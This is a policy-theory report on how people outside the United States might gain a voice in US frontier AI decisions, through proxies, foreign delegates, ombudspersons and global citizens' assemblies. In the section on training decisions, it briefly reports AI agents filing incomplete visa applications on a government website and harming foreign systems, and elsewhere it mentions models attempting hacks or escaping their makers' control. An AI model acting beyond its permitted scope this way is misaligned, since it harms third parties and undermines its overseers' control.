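# Proxy representatives and global citizens' assemblies as a voice for non-Americans in US decisions on AI

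## Who decides about US frontier AI, and who is left out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies in the United States build most of them, and the people who could overrule those companies (the president, Congress, US courts) owe their positions to Americans. More than nine in ten people live outside the United States. Political theorists, campaigners and some AI developers have proposed giving them a say through proxies who speak for people who never chose them, delegates from other countries, ombudspersons who take complaints, and citizens' assemblies with members drawn by lot from the whole world.

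In this report, a "US project" is frontier AI work that people in the United States control, whether companies or a government-led programme run it. "Outsiders", or "non-citizens", are people who are not US citizens and live outside the country, but are affected by decisions made there.

### The people who decide

In late 2026, most decisions about frontier AI are made inside the companies. Senior executives choose what to train, how much computing power to spend on it and when to put it on sale, and a board of directors can question or replace them. Congress could bind the companies by law, and in June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes what else happened in one week that month: the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI; a day later OpenAI, the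 company behind ChatGPT, published its own plan for federal rules; and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI's plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argued that choices about frontier AI belong to democratic processes and that the United States is well placed to help shape governance for the world. Because the plan proposed a federal framework, the democratic processes it meant were American.

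Two months later, the largest developers met officials at the White House to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were kept from the public, which annoyed smaller AI labs. People outside the US had even less chance of seeing them.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. As IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its own models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team will check that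 the monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

All of this is voluntary. Trump calls the promises "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn them into law one day. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, pointed to two gaps: the government appoints no common auditor, so for now each company finds its own, and the signatories did not agree on a single testing method.

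People outside the United States have no part in these arrangements, at least in the passages reproduced by IANS and Republic World in *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. Those passages mention them only as beneficiaries. The signatories want a positive future for "the American people and the world" and a safe one "for everyone". They also hope to earn the confidence of "the public", which may or may not include people abroad. Foreigners get no seat, no hearing and no way to complain. Ordinary Americans don't either, but they can write to a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected.

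On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose is to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests "of all Americans". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump's list includes no foreign government or international body. A church with congregations abroad could raise their concerns, but nothing obliges it to. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an external participant, according to Hindustan Times's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120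 days to report on subjects that range from cybersecurity and civil liberties to the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. Trahan objected that it has no authority from Congress.

Clayton has talked about going beyond voluntary promises. In a television interview on October 17, he said the task force was considering whether to require developers to report incidents, so that companies and federal agencies could respond together (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). MeriTalk's account of the scheme does not mention foreign regulators. On December 3, officials met the signatories again and set some deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to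 have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

### Four kinds of decision

Four kinds of decisions about AI matter to non-Americans. They are best discussed separately, because a mechanism that has some influence over one kind may have none over another.

Training decisions settle whether to build a more capable system and how fast. Republic World noted that the September summit came after company heads had suggested slowing down to avoid risking a loss of control, yet the four layers contain no limit on pace. Trump said at the event, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." These decisions can affect people abroad before a product goes on sale, because a system still being tested can act on the open internet. According to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk, Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) submitted 20 incomplete nonimmigrant visa applications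 between May and August 2026 through the State Department's website, a service for foreigners. Computer systems in other countries, including Australia's Medicare portal, have also been harmed.

Release decisions determine who gets a finished system and when. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If the developer gives it to US banks first, those banks can repair their systems, but a bank in Jakarta that runs the same software stays exposed, along with its depositors, until it gets access too. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, criminals get it on the same day as the Jakarta bank, which can also put those depositors at risk.

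Developers also make default decisions, which set how a model behaves when no user or business customer has given it special instructions. These decisions cover what it refuses, how blunt it is, and which account of a disputed matter it treats as neutral. When a student in Lahore asks a chatbot about Kashmir, the answer reflects choices developers made in California, probably without her in mind.

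Sharing decisions, such as those on prices, taxes, access to computing power and compensation when something goes wrong, concern who gains from AI and who carries the risk. The governments that signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the AI supply chain expect growth to reach every level of that chain and to raise demand for energy and critical minerals. A miner in a country with the right ores could benefit directly from that growth, while a farm worker in a country without them can only hope that some of the gains spill over.

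The Accord bears on training and release through safety checks. It addresses defaults only where they fall under "alignment", the fit between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend, and it does not address sharing.

### Affected or subjected

Whether outsiders have any claim to a say in these decisions depends on who belongs to the group that gets to decide, a question democratic theorists have long disputed and call the boundary problem.

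One answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law that what touches all must be approved by all. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to people whom a state can coerce through its laws and policies.

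A woman in Nairobi might answer customer emails for a European retailer until a developer in San Francisco releases an agent that does the same work for a fraction of her wage, and the retailer ends her contract. Under the all-affected principle, she has a serious claim to a say in the release because she lost her livelihood as a result, even though she never had an account with the developer. She has no claim under the all-subjected principle, because no US law binds her, no US official can fine her, and losing work to a product is different from having to obey a rule.

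That second answer holds only if "subjected" is read narrowly. US export rules on advanced chips can constrain a data centre in Kenya, and a developer's terms of use would bind the woman if she signed up. In Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), a collection of working papers, Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius consider several ways of deciding who counts as subject to a law and reject them all. Goodin adds that, in his experience, people who use the all-subjected principle to defend today's electorates tend to abandon it once he shows them how far it, too, would widen the vote.

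The all-affected principle has the opposite problem. It includes so many people that even its supporters get nervous. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. Goodin recalls that Dahl passed on a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that people in his country should take part in US elections, given how those elections affect them. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the remark as absurd, though he was plainly uneasy about where it led.

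Warren answers three objections of this sort. The first is that a very large electorate has weak common ties and gives each member almost no say. He replies that the group can form around a single issue and need not replace the national community. The second comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined several men wanting to marry the same woman. Her choice affects them all deeply, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Warren replies that the interests that count are those in governing and developing one's own life, and that giving the suitors a vote would override the woman's. The third is Goodin's own observation that the principle, taken literally, would give everyone a vote on everything. Warren says this follows only if every effect counts equally. In his version, a person's claim grows with the damage to her basic interests, and it could be met without a vote, through a hearing, legal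 standing, an advocacy group that represents her, or the ability to walk away.

These replies keep the principle from being absurd, and they suit AI fairly well, since the mechanisms are mostly hearings and advocates. But Warren's version still requires someone to know whose basic interests are at stake. AI makes that harder, because when a training run begins nobody can say with much confidence whose they will be, and the woman in Nairobi would not have known to ask for a say.

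Laura Valentini doubts that either principle settles the matter. In Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), she separates the questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. She argues that facts about who is affected often bear on the "how". In the Nairobi case, this would mean that the developer should find out how its agent will affect workers like the woman and take that into account, but it would not necessarily mean that she should help decide. Much of the disagreement over outsiders and AI is about this difference between having one's interests counted and taking part.

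### The channels outsiders already have

Nobody abroad starts from zero. Outsiders have governments, money and feet, and the case for new mechanisms depends on showing that these fall short.

Governments are the obvious channel, since they meet at AI summits and sign agreements with Washington. The declaration from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories and dealt mainly with safety and equitable access. By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the emphasis had moved to voluntary measures led by industry, which, as MeriTalk noted, fits the Trump administration's positions. Smaller groups of states have signed texts such as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. A government with chip plants or minerals can bargain over supply, though what it wants in return may have little to do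 with how fast a US company trains its next model. Poor states have less to offer. Some governments also do not represent their people, which is a reason proposers give for wanting a channel that bypasses them.

Customers have influence through the market. A foreign business that dislikes a model's defaults can switch to a competitor, and developers notice when enough customers leave. This gives the most weight to those who spend the most. It does nothing for the woman in Nairobi, because the customer was the retailer, and the retailer is satisfied.

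In October 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that a public movement called Team Human had launched to demand an international agreement to slow AI down. Non-Americans can march for such an agreement and may well move their own governments, but US senators have less reason to worry about them because they cannot vote in the next US election.

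Proponents conclude that outsiders need a representative who takes part in the decision or has access to the people making it. In *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, Boudou rejects a global electorate and prefers to build on existing institutions. He suggests that self-appointed representatives may do more for affected foreigners than extending the vote worldwide would. This political conjecture needs to be tested against cases.

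Others argue that a state must not wrong foreigners but owes them no share in its decisions, because it answers to its own citizens, who elect its government, pay for it, live under its laws and can vote it out. On this view, a president who let outsiders' wishes outweigh those of voters would be failing the only people able to hold him to account, and foreigners have their own governments to bargain for them.

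## Influence and consultative cover: definitions and a test

Suppose a US developer flies the woman from Nairobi to San Francisco, listens to her for a day, and then releases its agent on the date it had already chosen. She has had a voice, which is an opportunity to be heard before a decision, whether or not it changes the decision, but no influence. Influence is the difference between what the decision-maker does and what it would have done without outsiders' input. She would have had influence if the developer had delayed the release because of what she said, and control only if the release could not go ahead without her agreement.

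The developer may also gain from the day. If newspapers report that it planned the release with African workers, it has won legitimacy without changing anything. Consultative cover is the legitimacy that a decision-maker gets from a consultation beyond the influence it conceded. Even an honest company that doesn't intend to gain cover gets it whenever the public overestimates how much a consultation changed. Nobody can measure cover exactly, because legitimacy has no unit, but we can estimate it roughly by comparing what people believe a consultation changed with what it did change.

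### Persuading and voting

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished two ways of affecting a decision. Niesen's *Re-Inventing the Wheel?* uses the distinction to explain Bentham's later plan for foreign members of parliament who could speak and propose motions but not vote. Such members would have an "influence of understanding over understanding", because they could change other people's minds. They would lack the "influence of will over will" that comes with a vote, which counts even if it persuades nobody.

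Bentham's distinction is about how influence works, not how much of it someone has. One vote in a chamber of 500 may never decide anything, while a Kenyan engineer who spots a flaw in a safety test might get a release postponed without a vote. But the engineer, unlike a voter, depends on the developer being willing to listen. Most proposed mechanisms for outsiders offer only persuasion.

### The counterfactual test

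To measure influence, a researcher has to compare what happened with something that did not happen. Let D be a decision, such as delaying a release by three months. Then:

influence on D = (probability of D with the input) − (probability of D without it)

If hearing from outsiders raised the chance that the developer would delay its release from 10 to 30 per cent, the outsiders' influence was 20 percentage points, even if the developer then released on time. Influence can also be negative, for example if foreign pressure annoys a senator who was about to support a delay.

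Suppose a developer convenes a global assembly, which makes 20 recommendations about how a chatbot should behave. Sixteen match what the developer already planned. Of the other four, the developer adopts one and rejects three. It can truthfully announce that it accepted 17 of the 20, or 85 per cent, but the assembly changed the developer's plans on at most one of the four points where they disagreed.

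It is "at most" one because the developer might have made that change anyway, perhaps because a big customer wanted it. If there was a 60 per cent chance of that, the assembly added 0.4 of a decision. The 16 matching recommendations may also have mattered a little, since companies sometimes drop their plans. If each plan had a 95 per cent chance of surviving without the assembly's support and was certain to survive with it, the assembly added 0.05 of a decision for each, or 0.8 in all. Together with the 0.4 from the contested point, that makes about 1.2 extra decisions, compared with the 17 in the announcement.

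Studies of real assemblies have often measured influence the way this developer does. Vrydagh (2023) criticises earlier research for assuming that an assembly had an effect wherever its recommendations matched the text of later policies, as if politicians had no plans of their own. His method also considers what decision-makers wanted at the start. When he applied several methods to one citizens' panel on transport in Brussels, the measured impact varied with the method.

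The counterfactual approach in *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* is closer to the formula, because the researcher must ask whether a decision would have happened without the consultation. Applied to Berlin's climate assembly, it showed that only a small share of proposals had influenced policy. Many of the rest overlapped with policies the city already had or was planning.

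Pfeffer and Newig, in *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, did the same for more than 450 recommendations from six climate assemblies in five Western European countries. The citizens consistently asked for more ambitious policies than their governments had, but only two assemblies, France's and Berlin's, had any effect on decisions, and France's had the most. France's leaders had promised in advance to act on the results, the assembly's members could draft legislation, and the public was watching. Germany's national assembly had no formal tie to parliament or government, and it came late, with the aim of influencing coalition talks after an election. These findings show more directly whether the assemblies changed decisions than a count of adopted recommendations would, but they are less certain because they rest on documents and on experts' judgements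 of what governments would otherwise have done.

### Which recommendations get taken up

Uptake is what a decision-maker does with recommendations (adopt them, alter them, reject them with reasons or ignore them). The best evidence on how selective it can be comes from Spanish local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 consultations held between 2007 and 2011 in 25 municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. In 2014 the researchers used official records, media reports and 162 interviews to find out what had become of each proposal.

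Councils carried out 35 per cent of the proposals in full, altered or partly carried out about a third, and rejected the rest. In the researchers' statistical model, a proposal that fitted existing practice had a 42 per cent chance of being carried out in full, against 26 per cent for one that challenged it. The chance was 46 per cent with full support from both the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants, and 17 per cent without it. Expensive proposals did worse than cheap ones. Font and colleagues conclude that councils would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals even if no resident had asked for them.

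The design of the consultation made some difference. Proposals from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend money the council has set aside, had a 51 per cent chance of being carried out in full, against 30 per cent for other kinds of consultation. Proposals were also more likely to be carried out when the consultation had a facilitator, outside experts and good information, though this may partly be because councils spend more on consultations they already mean to act on.

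The reality may be worse than these figures, because badly run consultations leave few records and council staff supplied much of the information. Most of the proposals were also small, and the people making them could vote the council out, whereas non-Americans cannot vote out a US president. I expect a frontier developer to be at least as selective about outsiders' proposals as these councils were about those of their own voters.

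### Two scales of participation

The older and better-known scale is the ladder in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks ways of involving citizens in US planning programmes by how much power they give people over the end product. InventCulture, a European online inventory, lists the ladder's eight rungs in three groups. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, only look like participation. Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism, because people may hear and speak but the powerful still decide. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of real power. Arnstein calls consultation on its own a "sham", since nothing assures people that their views will count (reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*).

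The second scale, the Democracy Levels framework, was made for AI. Its levels describe control passing step by step from a single authority, such as a developer, to a democratic process. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues borrow the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the developer keeps |
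|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | Makes recommendations when the developer asks | The choice of question and the final say |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | A veto or right to amend, on terms fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of whether to start a process |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, such as a planned release, and binds | The design of the system |
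| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Nothing within the agreed field |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1, although two of them worked for Meta. They rate Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, at L4 for its binding rulings on individual posts but only L1 for its policy advice. They also warn against moving to higher levels too quickly, because a binding process commits the developer to a bad decision if participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate.

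Both scales rank people's formal power rather than their influence. An L1 panel can change a developer's mind about a release, while an L3 panel may have binding power only over a chatbot's tone. The scales also don't specify whose power they rank. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles for a model, arguably moved the company from L0 to L1. But the participants were a sample of the US public, so the company stayed at L0 for the woman in Nairobi.

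### Six questions for any mechanism

A mechanism can fail to influence a decision for several reasons, and each suggests a question to ask before looking at any results.

1. Who sets the question? The convenor, meaning the body that pays for a consultation, sets its question or receives its results, can leave out whatever is in dispute. People asked how a developer should introduce an agent in Kenya cannot easily answer that it should not.
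2. Which kind of decision is open: training, release, defaults or sharing? Some decisions are closed before anyone is consulted. Once a developer has signed the contracts for a training run, outsiders' objections will probably make little difference.
3. What may participants know? They cannot object to a danger they have never heard of, and developers keep many test results on unreleased models confidential.
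4. Does the decision-maker owe a reasoned reply? A useful reply says what the developer had planned before the consultation as well as what it accepted. Without that, nobody can tell the 16 easy recommendations from the four contested ones.
5. Who can end the mechanism? If the developer can, the organisers have a reason to avoid results that would annoy it.
6. What does ignoring it cost? Leverage is the power to impose a cost on a decision-maker that disregards you. Voters have it, and so do large customers. An assembly may have some if enough people are watching.

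### A sincere consultation and a cynical one

Suppose a developer wants to know how its chatbot should discuss religious law. It brings together 200 people from 40 countries and intends to do whatever they recommend, but they recommend what it had already planned. Because the recommendation changes nothing, it has no influence, though that seems a harsh judgment of a sincere effort.

How much influence a consultation had depends on when one measures it. Suppose the participants endorsed the developer's existing plan, but before the meeting there was a 30 per cent chance that they would want something else. If they had, the developer would have changed its plan, which it would never have done without them. The consultation therefore had 30 percentage points of influence before the meeting, even though the recommendation it produced had none. But a developer determined to ignore any disagreement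 would have looked the same that day. Outsiders can distinguish the two kinds of developer only when participants disagree with the plan, which is why contested points matter so much.

Ireland is closer to the cynical case. Pfeffer writes in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026) that Irish politicians widely accepted that policy on abortion and same-sex marriage had to change, but feared a backlash from voters. Citizens' assemblies let them share the blame. The assemblies gave the politicians cover, but they also had influence if the politicians would otherwise have kept putting the changes off. A consultation can therefore do both, and the convenor's motives don't settle whether it did either.

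Pfeffer and Newig, in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, accept this and suggest welcoming some of politicians' strategic use of assemblies. That is sensible, but it helps mainly when leaders are already inclined toward the right decision. It may also work less well for outsiders. Irish politicians could point to an assembly of their voters' fellow citizens, but a US president who wanted to slow a training run would get little protection at home from an assembly of mostly foreigners.

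### Capture, or a first step

Some critics think weak forms of participation can do harm. Besson, in *Democratic Representation in, through, and by International Organizations*, warns that companies, philanthropists and campaign groups are increasingly capturing international organisations, sometimes in the name of "inclusion" and "participation". The "stakeholders" who gain a place often represent only themselves, or people who never authorised them. Besson and Martí, in *No International Democratic Representation without Institution*, add that organisers rarely consider how this affects the states that represent the same people.

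Their subject is public bodies that make international law, and a company asking people about its own product is not capturing one of those. But the same danger arises when the company uses the answers to oppose public rules. For instance, a developer could invite a few friendly Kenyan charities to a meeting and later tell Kenya's government that it has already heard from Kenyans. Ovadya and colleagues give decision-makers several reasons to share power, including less criticism, thanks to "process legitimacy", and quicker progress towards the regulation a company prefers. A company might get both benefits from an L1 consultation that shares no power, which gives it an incentive to hold one.

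They reply to critics that weak voice can grow. Organisations need practice, and taking on too much at once can backfire. A public scale also makes it easier to catch a company that claims to be more democratic than it is, and they note that gaps between democratic ideals and reality have often driven reform. Niesen similarly argues for giving foreigners a right to speak without a vote, because this could build the trust that stronger shared institutions need.

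There is little evidence that weak consultations turn into strong ones. The Spanish figures suggest only that firmer commitments go with more uptake. Holding many consultations does not seem to be enough either. Table.Media's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reported on a study of 57 German citizens' councils that found only marginal direct effects and called the councils "fig leaves", although the climate movement that commissioned the study was promoting a council of its own. A developer that wanted to show its consultations were growing stronger could publish, before the next one, its existing plans and the grounds on which it may reject a recommendation. This would be fairly easy and would bring it close to L2.

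## Proxies and foreign delegates: speaking for people who did not choose you

Some theorists would rather give outsiders a representative with a permanent seat than a one-time consultation, because a representative can read the papers for the next meeting and object again. This could be a proxy representative, who speaks for people who did not choose her and cannot remove her, or a foreign delegate, whom another country usually chooses and can recall.

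Proxies differ mainly in who authorises them to speak and who can penalise them, for instance by voting them out, withdrawing their funding or damaging their reputation.

### Virtual representation and the Stamp Act

In 1765 the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. George Grenville, the prime minister, agreed that people should pay only the taxes their representatives had approved, but he argued that Parliament already represented the colonists. Most people in Britain couldn't vote either, and Birmingham and Leeds had no members of their own, yet Parliament was supposed to look after the whole nation. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* describes this idea, called virtual representation, as the view that representatives may advance the interests of a constituency that did not elect them. No colonist had authorised Parliament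 to represent them, and only British voters could punish it for representing them badly.

Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765) that the colonies were in a different position from Birmingham. He granted that virtual representation could work inside Britain. A Birmingham merchant without a vote had friends and relations who voted, and he might acquire a vote himself. Above all, he paid the same taxes as voters and members of Parliament, so they could not hurt him without hurting themselves. Colonists lacked this protection, because a tax that applied only in America might cost English voters nothing. Dulany warned that measures which badly hurt the colonies could even become popular in England, if voters expected to pay less as a result. He admitted that the harm would eventually reach Britain, but thought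 few voters would bother to follow the reasoning that showed this.

Edmund Burke, the politician most often associated with virtual representation, did not think it covered the American colonists. In 1775 he mockingly asked Parliament whether its force crossed the Atlantic more easily than it had reached neighbouring Wales. Burke thought virtual representation required shared interests and fellow feeling. In *A Letter from the Right Hon. Edmund Burke* (1792), he denied that Irish Catholics, who then had no vote, were virtually represented by a Protestant parliament. They had no hold on the candidates, who "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared them".

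Whether virtual representation passes Dulany's test depends on the decision about AI. If a training run might produce a system that escapes its makers' control, a company director in San Francisco is in as much danger as a farmer in Punjab, and she may protect him by protecting herself. They could still disagree about how much danger to accept, since she may own shares that will rise if the run succeeds. Virtual representation is much weaker for decisions about how to share AI's benefits. A tax rule that keeps AI profits in the United States could be popular there because the money doesn't go abroad.

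### Surrogates and self-appointed representatives

Politicians sometimes choose to speak for people outside their districts, which the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls surrogate representation. Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, discusses her example of Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman who saw himself as representing gay and lesbian citizens throughout the country. Only his constituents could vote for or against him, and he told them what he was doing. Montanaro treats their approval as a kind of informal authorisation, because they could have withdrawn it at the next election. A senator who spoke up for workers in Nairobi would depend on her voters in the same way, and they might tolerate her advocacy only while they lost nothing by it.

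Self-appointed representatives hold no office, so voters can't remove them. Montanaro's main example is the singer Bono, who campaigned on AIDS, debt and trade in Africa and said that he represented many Africans with no voice. "They haven't asked me to represent them," he added. Montanaro doesn't dismiss such people as undemocratic. They can build a constituency around a problem, such as climate change, and so reach people whom elections exclude because they live in another country. Any authorisation comes afterwards, from people who join, buy the book or publicly accept the claim to represent them. If representatives do badly, supporters can leave and other campaigners can criticise them.

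However, the people he speaks for often lack these powers. An African who disagrees with Bono can write an article about it, but she can't leave his organisation or stop buying his records if she never joined or bought any. Montanaro would judge self-appointed representatives by how responsive and inclusive they are. Those standards are sensible, but nobody is responsible for applying them, and a developer looking for a friendly campaigner to invite has little reason to be strict.

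### Official proxies for future generations

Some governments have created public bodies to speak for absent people. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched liberal democracies for public bodies that bring the interests of future generations into lawmaking. To qualify, a body needed regular access to parliament or government and a remit that covered more than one policy area. Rose found 25, of which 16 still existed.

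Their powers vary widely. The speaker of Israel's parliament appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations from a public committee's nominees. He could examine bills and had a suspensive veto, which could delay a law but not block it. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could take legal action. Belgium's council on sustainable development, which includes unions, employers and environmental groups, can't block anything, but the government must give reasons when it rejects the council's advice. Only four of the 25 had any such "hard power", meaning a power that prevents politicians from simply ignoring the proxy.

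The Israeli and Hungarian offices had the most tools, and both closed amid political quarrels and changes of government. Israel left the post empty while the law that created it was still in force. Hungary replaced its ombudsman with a deputy commissioner who must go through a superior to reach the government. Rose counts nine independent guardians of this kind, five of which have closed, although Hungary and Wales set up successors. Only two of the ten stakeholder councils, which mostly just advise, have closed.

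These numbers are too small to prove that proxies with strong powers don't last as long. But a proxy who can delay a law gives politicians a motive to get rid of her, and the people she speaks for can't vote to protect her. To Rose's knowledge, the United States has never had a national proxy for future generations, even though many of them will be American, and a proxy for foreigners would have fewer natural allies in Congress.

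| Form | Who authorises the representative | Who can sanction the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Voters at home, who had other things in mind | Voters at home |
| Surrogate | The surrogate's own voters, by approving of the extra work | The surrogate's own voters |
| Self-appointed | Members, buyers, the media and anyone who accepts the claim | Supporters who leave, and critics |
| Official proxy | The parliament or government that makes the appointment | That parliament or government, by closing the office or leaving it empty |
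| Foreign delegate | Usually another country's government, parliament or voters | Whoever in that country chose the delegate |

### Boudou's proposal

*Representing non-citizens* (2023), by the political theorist Benjamin Boudou, proposes combining several of these forms: states would exchange representatives, appoint ombudspersons to take complaints, listen to self-appointed representatives, and make room for groups that deliberate or advocate on behalf of non-citizens. These measures would work within existing nation-states and could begin gradually. Boudou wants to satisfy cosmopolitans, who think everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, without giving up the bounded citizenry that defenders of the nation-state think democracy needs.

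He includes non-citizens who live in the country, whom the United States already counts when it divides up seats in the House of Representatives. Rush, Hall and Barreto explain in *The Importance of Counting All Immigrants for Apportionment and Redistricting* that the Fourteenth Amendment requires the government to count every resident, citizen or not. Texas's count therefore includes a Kenyan nurse in Houston, although she can't vote, but not her sister in Nairobi.

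Boudou responds much as Warren does to the familiar objection that such a scheme includes too many people. He puts basic interests, such as security, health and education, ahead of mere wants. A Kenyan patient whose hospital runs on software that a new model can break into would therefore have priority over a Kenyan who finds the model's jokes offensive. This considerably reduces the number of people to include. The priority of the woman who lost her customer-service job is less clear, because work isn't among Boudou's examples, although her wages may pay for all three of those. Someone also has to rank these claims, and if the developer does it, the developer chooses who may challenge it.

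Another objection is that foreign representatives undermine a people's right to govern itself. Boudou, who is thinking mainly of immigration policy, answers that this depends on what self-determination means. If it means non-interference, the objection succeeds. He prefers to define it as non-domination, which requires a people to consider its power over others and give them some institutional way to contest it. On this view, the right to self-government does not entitle a country to upend lives abroad without answering to anyone there.

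Many believers in non-interference will reject this definition. Boudou's answer also supports more than he proposes. He says non-domination leads to shared authority over decisions, but an ombudsperson or a campaigner has no such authority. If Americans dominate Kenyans through AI, a Kenyan who gains a right to complain is still dominated, though perhaps a little less. Boudou can reply that these measures are first steps, but then a lot depends on whether further steps follow.

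### The argument for proxies

Proxies of every kind rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Someone can know what outsiders' interests are without holding a vote.
2. A proxy can press those interests on the people who decide.
3. Pressing a person's interests gives that person a say.
4. So a proxy can give outsiders a say.

The claim about knowledge is true of some interests. We know without a vote that people in Nairobi want to avoid an engineered epidemic and keep criminals out of their bank accounts. On less obvious matters, a proxy can survey and interview the people it represents, a great advantage that proxies for future people lack. Israel's commissioner said he tried to keep the widest range of choices open for future people instead of guessing what they would want.

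Knowing what outsiders want is not enough for a proxy when they disagree with each other. Students in Lahore and Delhi may want opposite answers from a chatbot about Kashmir. Someone with an incurable disease may want developers to hurry, while her healthy brother wants them to slow down. An election would not reveal a common interest in these cases either, but it would at least settle which side won. A proxy has to choose a side or present both, and if she presents both, the developer can pick the one it prefers.

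How effectively a proxy can press interests depends on her access and her job security. Nearly all of Rose's proxies could advise and publish recommendations. Fewer than half took part in formulating policy, and only Israel's had access to the stage at which politicians adopt it. A proxy who hopes for reappointment may also criticize whoever reappoints her less. Wales appointed its Future Generations Commissioner for a single seven-year term, which removes that temptation. A US developer could do the same, but a company can change its own rules more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

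The claim that arguing for someone's interests gives her a say is the weakest of the three. A court can appoint a guardian to protect a child's inheritance. If the guardian does well, the child's interests affect the outcome, but the child has no say in it. Suppose a proxy persuades a developer to delay its agent by three months. The woman in Nairobi keeps her job for another three months, but she takes no part in the decision and never learns that anyone argued for her.

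Defenders could borrow an answer from Montanaro, who allows authorisation after the fact. If the woman hears what the proxy said and endorses it, the proxy becomes more like her representative. This seems right if she does hear about it and her refusal would have consequences. Without some way for her to instruct, correct or dismiss the proxy, the argument supports only the claim that a proxy can get some of her interests counted. That may be enough for people who think a developer owes foreigners consideration but no share in the decision, though it isn't enough under the all-affected principle.

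### Whose preferences go unmatched

Outsiders may not need a special proxy if ordinary voters and politicians already share their preferences. Belschner, Faleide and colleagues, in *Representation by proxy?* (2026), tested this idea on migrants without citizenship and people under the voting age, two groups who live in a democracy but can't vote there. They compared the policy preferences of 27,465 citizens and 1,185 national politicians in 14 countries, not including the United States.

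The researchers looked for two ways proxy representation might happen. Mechanical representation occurs when some voters happen to share the non-voters' preferences, so politicians who please those voters also please the non-voters. Solidarity representation occurs when voters or politicians believe the excluded group deserves representation and act on that belief.

Under-age youth and migrants both had some preferences that neither the general electorate nor politicians shared. Voters aged 18 to 25 did match the preferences of under-age youth, but no group of voters matched those of migrants. Compared with voters of similar left-right views, migrant non-voters were more supportive of letting refugees bring close relatives over and less supportive of higher plane ticket prices or compulsory Covid vaccination. Solidarity with migrants was also weaker. On a seven-point scale of how much each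 group deserves political representation, citizens gave both young people and adult citizens 5.6, but gave foreigners 4.7. Politicians gave higher ratings but also put foreigners (5.6) below adult citizens (6.2), although only 139 politicians answered these questions.

Belschner and colleagues conclude that proxy representation is a weak alternative to the vote, especially for migrants. Their study measured opinions, so it doesn't show how well a dedicated proxy with an office and a budget would do. It also covered people who live beside the voters, pay taxes there and have children in the same schools. People abroad lack those ties and would probably get less solidarity, though the researchers didn't ask about them.

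Mechanical representation might still help outsiders on particular issues. A call-centre worker in Ohio may fear the same AI agent as the woman in Nairobi, and the Ohio worker has a vote. Both would gain from a slower release. But the Ohio worker would also gain from a rule that moved customer-service jobs from Kenya to the US, and her senator would hear only her side.

### Why not let foreigners speak for themselves?

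Future generations need a proxy because they don't exist yet, but a woman in Nairobi has a phone, and anyone who proposes to speak for her should explain why they can't call her. *Shifting Borders, Shifting Political Representation* describes a similar long-standing and growing debate among theorists about whether refugees should represent themselves.

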